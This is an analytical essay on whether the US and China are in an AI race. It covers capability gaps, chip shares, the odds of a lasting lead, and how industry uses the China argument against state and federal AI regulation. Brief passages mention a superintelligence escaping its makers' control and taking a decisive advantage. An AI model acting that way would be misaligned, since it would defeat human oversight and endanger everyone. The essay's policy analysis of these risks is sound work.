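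The Chinese state also treats AI as more than an ordinary industry. Amadori and colleagues cite the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. They also cite reports that China had warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States, in case they gave away confidential information or American authorities detained them. Party leaders have set a goal of overcoming the country's technological chokepoints, and Chinese companies are working to replace foreign chips. These efforts show that Beijing wants to be able to build AI without American permission. They are weaker evidence that it is pursuing AGI, because a country that can't buy the best foreign chips would also want its own for cars, phones and missiles.

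Chinese state media also portray AI as a race with the United States. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found that Xinhua, China's state news agency, celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead and left the United States following. Xinhua was boasting about a product, not forecasting world domination, so this does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim.

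The latest contrary evidence comes from September 2026, when three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports an earlier, similar complaint from Anthropic, which attributed more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with these companies and has asked for tighter controls on them, but that doesn't make its figures wrong.

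If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese companies badly want better models, but not that the Chinese state wants to reach AGI first. A company that uses distillation to learn from a stronger model's answers can catch up with that model, but needs something more to overtake it. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

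On the present evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government supports their industry but has not made AGI its goal. That could change quickly. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for a slowdown. But if the party takes an intelligence explosion seriously, it has new reasons both to fear losing a race and to avoid one.

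### How close the two countries are

Bauschard (2026) objected in *The Race to What?* that "China has the lead" means little until someone says what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more of its factories. The available figures measure different things and give conflicting results.

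Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to estimate how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best publicly available closed models. He estimated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind, so China led in open-weight models.

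Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a larger gap in October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers only cybersecurity and was published a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It is arguably the more relevant of the two estimates for security, because cyberattacks matter more to an army than a broad average of test scores does. The newer model may have changed the gap, however.

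Both estimates compare kinds of models, not countries. They leave out Chinese models that companies keep closed, which could make China look weaker than it is. They also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, which could make China look closer to the United States than it is. OpenAI, for example, had not released Astra when it paused training in August.

The difference in resources is much larger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else about 10%. It also estimated that export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

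| What someone measured | Result | What it can't show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark scores, December 2026 | Best open-weight model about three months behind | Unreleased models; closed Chinese models | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Open-weight models six to seven months behind | The effect of newer models | Epoch AI |
| Share of advanced AI chips, 2024 | United States ahead by about five to one | How many chips any one project can use | AI Futures Project |
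| Company spending on AI chips, 2025 | United States ahead by about four to one | How well companies use their chips | AI Futures Project |
| Number of data centres | United States ahead by more than ten to one | Their size; definitions vary | Bauschard |
| Money behind two developers | $13 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI; about $2 billion in total for Zhipu | The rest of either industry | Transformer |

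A country with a fifth of its rival's chips can still be close behind if it concentrates them. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most computing power, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips, that OpenAI had between 5% and 10%, and that DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10% of the world total. The leading American company might by then have 15% to 20%, so the American advantage would shrink from five times as many chips to between one and a half and two times as many. On that basis, the group forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028.

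Raschka's estimate fits the forecast, but the forecasters' explanation doesn't fit events so well. They expected China to start concentrating its computing power in 2026, but Transformer found no sign of this. Chinese companies have stayed close without it. They may use their chips more efficiently or learn a great deal from American models, or benchmarks may make them look closer than they are. If they have kept up mostly by copying American models, the gap could widen once American companies find a way to stop them.

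The AI Futures Project also considered whether Chinese talent could make up for a shortage of chips, and concluded that it could not. It modelled a future in which AI gave a company a thousand times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best humans, and found that research would go only 25 times faster, because the company would lack the computing power to test all the new ideas. By comparison, the group wrote, a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times "barely even registers". This seems too dismissive. On the same figures, if each tenfold increase in talent multiplied the speed of research by the same amount, four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast.

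The group expects China to be in a strong position if the decisive years come in the 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028. It thinks China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, and not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

So the two countries' public models have similar capabilities, but their resources for building the next ones are far from equal. This affects how much the United States could slow down. If democracies can safely slow only by as much as their lead, as Amodei argues, a three-month lead allows very little slowing. If the lead rests mainly on chips, as Parrack argues, slowing the training of new models would not use it up, because the United States would still have the chips afterwards.

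American officials and Chinese state media have drawn convenient conclusions from the same evidence. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Liu and Widder found that American officials took this as a sign that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua said the American blockade had failed. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu cheered the model but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

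### Whether the first to arrive would stay ahead

The case for a lasting advantage depends on AI speeding up AI research, which would magnify a small lead. At the 25-fold speed in the AI Futures Project's model, a three-month lead would equal a little over six years of progress at the old pace. The leader could use that time to develop weapons its rival could not match. Rendall and colleagues review the main proposals for doing this, which include finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile shield with no gaps. Either could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. The AI Futures Project thought small differences in the enforcement of chip controls could decide whether America or China dominated the future.

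Each step in this argument is open to a serious objection. Arbel and Tokson emphasise that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods largely secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A leader can therefore speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible.

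Copying protects the follower less if research has already sped up. A four-month delay is short today, but if research moved 25 times faster, it would equal more than eight years of progress at today's pace. The follower would need to steal the finished model or use its own AI to copy faster. Theft is plausible, since Arbel and Tokson think American AI companies' security is often too weak to keep out a capable foreign government. A company that expected its model to determine the future would have strong reason to improve its security first, though this would slow its own researchers.

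Some technological leads have lasted for decades despite determined rivals. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI combines ideas that spread easily with hardware that doesn't, so a lasting lead would probably have to come from the hardware. The AI Futures Project believes strongly in a decisive lead and Arbel and Tokson don't, but they agree that an advantage could last in chips and the capacity to make them.

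Faster research might also run into diminishing returns. Arbel and Tokson point out that each equal improvement in AI has so far required multiplying the computing power. Unless self-improvement overcomes that pattern, followers will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. Chips and electricity could also limit progress, and China may have the advantage in electricity.

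Even a major technical breakthrough takes time to turn into military power. As Bauschard writes, somebody has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. Very capable AI could shorten all of this, but a country that leads in software and lags in manufacturing would have to catch up while its rival responded. Nuclear weapons make a technical lead even harder to turn into military dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent opponent. Many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so a cyberattack would not easily disable them. The rival might also attack before the leader was ready if it believed it was about to lose the ability to defend itself.

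For the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, AI research has to accelerate sharply, the follower has to fail to copy the results in time, the leader has to turn those results into weapons, and the weapons have to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Nobody knows the real odds, but if each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. A 6% chance of permanent Chinese domination would still deserve attention, but it would not obviously justify taking a similar risk of extinction to prevent it.

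The leader would also have to keep control of its own AI. Bauschard noticed that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that AI could escape human control but described the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he discussed China. Amodei has a partial answer, because he also wrote that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, but those companies may not succeed. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for alignment and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. If the winner's superintelligence then escapes, the AI gains the decisive advantage and the winning country loses along with everyone else.

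An AI able to outwit a nuclear power's generals, engineers and spies could probably also outwit its makers, so anyone who finds the first danger believable should take the second seriously too. The first country to reach AGI might gain a lasting advantage, but that is far from guaranteed, as talk of a finish line suggests it is.

### A Chinese lead without AGI

The most persuasive defence of the race view doesn't depend on China seeking AGI. In his September 2026 essay, which Bauschard quotes, Amodei argued that a Chinese lead in AI would put the projects associated with the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", and he gave AI-driven drones as an example. He had argued more carefully in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money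 and attention to military uses. Together with its large industrial base, this could give China a commanding lead.

On this view, the evidence that China is not racing to AGI is not very reassuring. A country that spreads AI through its factories may end up better at making drones than one whose companies build the most capable chatbot. China's leaders also wouldn't need to plan for domination, since they could acquire the means first and decide how to use them later. Even a temporary advantage could be enough, because a two-year lead in autonomous weapons could decide a war over Taiwan fought during that time.

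This is a good reason for the United States to take Chinese AI seriously, and Bauschard, who criticises Amodei's argument, agrees that the country can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. In his own example of a lead that would matter, China could carry out cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that the United States couldn't detect, counter or recover from. General AI models are useful for such attacks, so halting all frontier training would put the United States at some military disadvantage unless China halted too.

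But the argument supports a different programme from a race to AGI. If the danger is drones, the United States needs factories, components and anti-drone defences. If the danger is cyberattacks, it needs secure software and models that help defenders. It may also want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army. None of this requires American companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. A general model that its owners can't reliably control would also be a poor weapon. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further than the argument supports when he wrote, in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

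### Companies or countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be racing each other even without competition from China. They were founded or expanded partly out of fear of one another, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The distribution of chips supports this, since each of the leading American companies has far more computing power than DeepSeek.

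Governments nevertheless shape the contest. The US government decides which chips Chinese companies can buy, its security agencies accuse those companies of copying, and the Chinese government tells its experts where not to travel. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The contest would become one between states if the US started such a programme, or if the Chinese government put most of the country's chips into a single project.

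The American government has not consistently acted as though it were in that kind of race. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials who believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to let China buy chips that could help it get there. The sales make more sense if winning means having the world depend on American technology, as Sacks argued. But that is a contest for customers, in which the loser can try again with its next product.

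For now, the contest to build AGI is mainly between American companies, while the American and Chinese governments compete over chips, markets and military power. This matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down, because the United States can't give orders to Moonshot or DeepSeek but can make rules for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all at once. Most of the pressure that employees of those four companies describe comes from the competition among them.

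## How the race argument is used against regulation

Opponents of regulating American AI companies often argue that regulation would help China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Opponents have used the China argument repeatedly since 2024. They have lost some of the biggest fights, and most of their wins have other plausible causes.

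### California's SB 1047

An early example is the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test before release whether a model could cause mass casualties or similar harm, to keep the means to shut the model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

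California's legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, in September 2024, without citing China as a reason. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He had reason to worry about losing them to Texas, regardless of his views on China. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other prominent California Democrats. Because he faced so much pressure from companies and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the warning about China affected his decision.

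### Advice for the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its *AI Action Plan*, and AI companies used the race argument in their replies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several of them. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could burden developers, weaken the economy and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.

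OpenAI also used China to argue that developers should be free to train their models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The worry has some basis, since an American court can do little about what a company in Hangzhou trains on. But a duty to pay authors would make data more expensive, not unavailable, and American developers have far more money than Chinese ones. The *AI Action Plan* left out copyright. Trump sided with the companies in a speech on the day it was released, but the courts continued to decide the question case by case.

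Google asked for a federal measure to override or bar state laws on frontier models, which is known as preemption. The finished plan discouraged state regulation and called for removing regulatory barriers. But the government already favoured deregulation when the companies sent in their advice. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI two months earlier.

In its submission, Anthropic also wrote about China's advance and keeping America dominant, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". Chuck Schumer warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI, and he used the same speech to launch his plan for regulating it. Wanting to stay ahead of China therefore doesn't settle whether to regulate AI. A person who fears Chinese spies has a good reason to want the government to inspect AI companies' security.

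### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

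The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar on state AI laws, and by then even Cruz voted against it. Many senators who wanted to beat China also wanted to keep their states' laws on child safety, fraud and the imitation of musicians' voices. The bar offered no federal rules to replace them, so it would have left AI unregulated in many of these areas. Its supporters tried again late in the year, through the annual defence bill. NOTUS reported that both attempts failed because members of both parties opposed them.

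Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, the law firm Lathrop GPM's advice to clients, describes it as an order on federal preemption of state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband funding.

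Three large states passed frontier AI laws all the same:

- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
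- Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The two California bills are unusually comparable because they had the same author, went to the same governor and came during the same rivalry with China. They differed mainly in what they required. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires companies to publish what they do about safety, but does not require testing, audits or a way to shut models down. This difference explains Newsom's change of mind better than anything that happened in China.

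New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after negotiating a weaker version, which cut the top fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Industry pressure weakened the law but didn't stop it. The argument about racing China may have been part of that pressure, though fear of losing business to another state could explain the concessions just as well.

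Illinois acted after the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find software flaws had alarmed banks and federal officials, and as public hostility to AI was growing. It adopted a yearly audit requirement, which California had lost when SB 1047 was vetoed. State legislators also have less reason than members of Congress to be moved by an argument about national defence, since defence isn't their job.

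### An order postponed for twelve days

Mythos also prompted the White House's most serious attempt at oversight. In April 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. By May officials had drafted an executive order, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it on the 21st.

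Most of the draft consisted of instructions for federal agencies to defend their own computer systems. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the part about AI companies set up a voluntary review. A developer could ask whether its model's hacking abilities passed a classified threshold. If they did, the developer could give the government early access for up to 90 days, so that people could find and fix vulnerable software before the model came out. The draft included an explicit statement that none of this authorised a licence or permit.

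The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that the industry worried a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump in the hours before the decision. According to Semafor, their case succeeded because it appealed to accelerationists among the president's economic officials and the vice president's staff.

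The industry was divided over the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary review. Both companies compete with China at least as directly as Meta does, so the race alone can't explain why Zuckerberg lobbied against the order and they didn't.

Other accounts of the postponement don't mention China. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). That fits what else he did that day. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) includes a photograph of him at an event to loosen a rule on refrigerants, which had nothing to do with the AI race. Some in the technology industry also wondered why the Treasury should lead a cybersecurity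 programme. Several people told Nextgov that some of the chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

The order Trump signed on 2 June further weakens the China explanation. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called it nearly identical to the leaked draft, and the contest with China had not changed much in twelve days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The Commerce Secretary gained a role, and the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the ban on mandatory licensing.

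The lobbying probably cut 60 days from a review that the companies could have declined anyway. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the signed order as a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. In May, before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein took a gloomier view, writing that voluntary review should have been the minimum but had become the most this administration would accept.

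They also warned that without settled rules the government would still interfere, but through back channels and case by case. The White House had balked at a voluntary review of up to 90 days, but later in June it banned two of Anthropic's new models for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the administration had to use export control law, which is meant to keep technology from foreigners, because the country had no safety law for AI.

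### Washington's answer to the call for a slowdown

When Dario Amodei and several of his competitors called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage. On social media, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

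Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was nearly the opposite, since it assumed that rules would help Anthropic. A rule could hurt every company and small ones most, but it can't both bankrupt Anthropic and secure its position. Sacks had a better point about liability. He wrote that companies whose products enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, so they had a selfish reason to slow down. If so, though, existing liability law already slows American developers but not Chinese ones, and Sacks did not object to it.

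Mike Johnson's argument that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium was a reply to Bernie Sanders more than to the companies. Amodei and Sam Altman had asked for a slower pace with common safety standards, not a halt. House Democrats wanted something more modest still. Some of them asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Whether a safety test or a duty to report accidents would also help China is a separate question.

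Bessent was less dismissive, and belonged to the group in the administration that reportedly took the risk seriously and wanted the May order signed. In September he said that companies must answer for what they make and that America must stay ahead. In the spring he had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". That fear is reasonable, but a country needs a standard of its own before others can adopt it.

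By then Congress was divided and seven weeks from an election, and Garekar found no firm plans in either party. Congress would probably have passed nothing even if nobody had mentioned China. The administration had trouble agreeing on milder ideas too. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to set up a body through which frontier AI companies would regulate themselves. Officials circulated the draft for weeks before the work stalled.

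### Money in the midterm elections

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It also promised to support a single "national framework" for AI, a phrase NOTUS called an industry euphemism for blocking state laws.

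Its main rival, Public First, supports tighter rules. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend it on elections. Critics who suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit it can object to this money on the same grounds that others object to Andreessen's.

| Group | Main backers | What it does | Amounts | Source |
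|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg Brockman | Backs candidates who favour light national rules | $80.8 million raised; $37.6 million spent on campaigning for or against candidates | Citation Needed |
| Public First's main super PAC | Donors who want more regulation | Funds sister committees for each party | $3.9 million raised in the first half of 2026 | Public First |
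| Public First Action | Anthropic | Argues for AI safety rules | $20 million from Anthropic | Axios |
| Two Meta super PACs | Meta | Work on California's AI policy and on state elections elsewhere | Outside the federal totals | Transformer |
| American Edge Project | Meta | Advertises on Facebook and television about the race with China | Not an election committee | Transformer |

The figures for the largest network come from Citation Needed, a site run by the writer Molly White, and exclude an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The figures for the other side come from Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a filing with the election regulator, and from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists $25.2 million in receipts for the first three months of 2026, more than six times what Public First's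 main committee raised in half a year.

The American Edge Project makes the China argument most openly. Its head, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". When Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were falling for it. China may well run such propaganda, but Americans who live beside a data centre can have their own reasons to dislike it.

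Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, for The Intercept, that the two networks spent $50.7 million before the general election campaign, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, was running for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June. The contest was crowded and had money on both sides, so the result doesn't prove that the spending beat him. His law remained in place, and he said afterwards that the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

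After that the networks avoided close contests, and only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in hand, according to a summary of the same analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A researcher at the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and unwanted AI products.

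The results were poor for the industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which $170 million was crypto's, leaving about $80 million for AI. The groups won races that their candidates were going to win anyway, but most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates. The AI groups' largest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow".

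None of this money can explain the veto of SB 1047 or the first defeat of the ten-year bar, because Leading the Future did not yet exist. But the money may scare legislators away from regulating AI. White argues that crypto's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and a legislator who watched Bores face millions of dollars in attacks might decide to write bills about something else. That effect would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills legislators chose not to introduce.

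### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gave the belief behind these fights a name. The Regulation Sacrifice is the belief that a country must give up AI safety rules to win the race, or, as he puts it, "win first, tidy up later". His employer is a Chinese state university, which some American readers will hold against him, but he finds a milder form of the same habit in Beijing. When China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a general licensing requirement that had been in the draft. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

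1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race.
3. Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly regulated AI takes away.

On the first assumption, he points to how quickly Chinese models have caught up with American ones. A lasting lead is possible but far from guaranteed, and would probably have to come from an advantage in chips. His evidence on the other two assumptions, which are about regulation, is uneven.

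Abiri's best evidence against the second assumption comes from China. Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and its developers have still stayed close behind the Americans. Yet Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that China would obviously not impose anything similar on its own companies. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, but Abiri also reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. The delay supports his point that China regulates its AI companies, but it also shows that a safety rule can hold a company back for months.

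Much of the rest of his argument is analogy. He calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence that rules encourage innovation, and credits California's requirement for zero-emission cars with the rise of Tesla. That rule made carmakers sell electric cars, so it helped a company that made only electric cars. A rule that makes AI developers test for dangerous abilities creates no comparable market for more powerful AI. A research review he cites in a footnote concluded more cautiously that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technologies. By the same logic, AI safety rules would prompt innovation in safety, which would be well worth having but is different from speeding up AI.

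His other examples have similar trouble:

- British financial start-ups got to market 40% faster in a regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme. The comparison is with the regulator's ordinary approval process, so it shows that a light rule is quicker than a heavy one and not that a rule is quicker than none.
- The time American regulators take to review a new drug fell from a median of 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. That is a real success, but AI developers would regard a ten-month wait as a disaster.
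- IBM cut the time it needed to clear data for use by more than half after adopting common standards for recording where data came from. IBM reported this about its own programme, which no law required.
- A survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, though he presents it as early evidence on AI.

Abiri accepts that bad rules are costly. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. He concludes that a rule's design matters more than its existence, which is sensible but much weaker than his claim that the trade-off between safety and speed is "largely illusory".

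The May draft order is a more useful example than cars or medicines. Its 90-day review would have delayed only a model's release. The company could have kept training its next model during the review, and American security agencies would have had the finished one throughout. So although the review would have lasted about as long as the best public American model's lead over the best open Chinese one, the country would have lost very little in a race for military advantage. In a race for customers, the company would have lost three months of sales, which is a real but commercial cost.

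On the third assumption, Abiri asks whether deregulation helps or hinders a government in dealing with dangers such as disinformation and biological weapons. He is persuasive on biological weapons, because checking orders for synthetic DNA and testing models before release both depend on somebody having the authority to require them. He is less persuasive on disinformation, where he relies partly on labels that record how an image was made. The detection rates above 95% that he cites come from OpenAI's tests on pictures from its own image generator. A Russian intelligence unit can use a system that adds no labels, whatever American law requires.

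Abiri's test also covers only half of the comparison. Judging whether speed brings a net gain in security requires weighing the dangers that rules would reduce against what the country could do with its lead, such as fixing its own software before attackers find the flaws. He grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country protect its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. Neither he nor the people he criticises have measured how much security a month's lead provides.

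A stronger argument comes from combining his first and third assumptions. If rivals can copy or steal an American model within months, they will soon have whatever dangerous abilities American companies build. A shorter lead therefore reduces the security gained by building such a model first and makes guarding it properly more important. When opponents of regulation stress how close China is, they weaken their own case for haste and strengthen the case for security rules at AI companies.

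The most thoughtful arguments against regulation don't depend on a permanent lead, or even on China. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, fairly set out the case against it: a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, officials who choose which "trusted partners" see a model early can favor some companies over others, and the government may lack the staff, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a rule written around the largest current models may miss dangerous smaller ones built later. Legislators who regulate a technology this new will also make mistakes, and bad laws are hard to repeal.

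These are good reasons for short deadlines, exemptions for small companies and laws that expire unless renewed. New York's revenue threshold and the 30-day limit in the June order partly address them. But they are poor reasons for a ten-year bar on state laws, which would have committed the country to one guess about AI and prevented states from correcting it.

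## Whether company warnings are belief, marketing or lobbying

In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Senate to set up an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Two years later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to pay for the largest campaign against strict AI rules. Anthropic sells AI models while some of its researchers say AI could kill everyone. People explain such warnings as sincere belief, marketing or regulatory capture.

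The simplest explanation is that the people who build AI warn that it could cause a catastrophe because they sincerely believe it. The marketing explanation is that AI companies warn of catastrophe because doing so makes their products look powerful. Its supporters often use the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that relies on hype and spreads it. Vinsel had in mind academics and journalists who took technology companies' boasts at face value and turned them into fears. Critics now apply the word to AI companies that raise the fears themselves. The regulatory capture explanation is that a company frightens legislators into passing rules that its rivals will find harder to meet.

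All three predict that a company will warn the public while it raises money and talks to legislators, so a frightening speech by a chief executive proves very little. They differ on other points:

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Warnings in private and before there is a product; sacrifices that nobody demanded | Warnings that fade whenever they become expensive |
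| Marketing | Most warnings from whoever has most to sell | Investors who want fewer warnings |
| Regulatory capture | Steady support for detailed rules that rivals would find harder to meet | Support for rules that fall hardest on the speaker |

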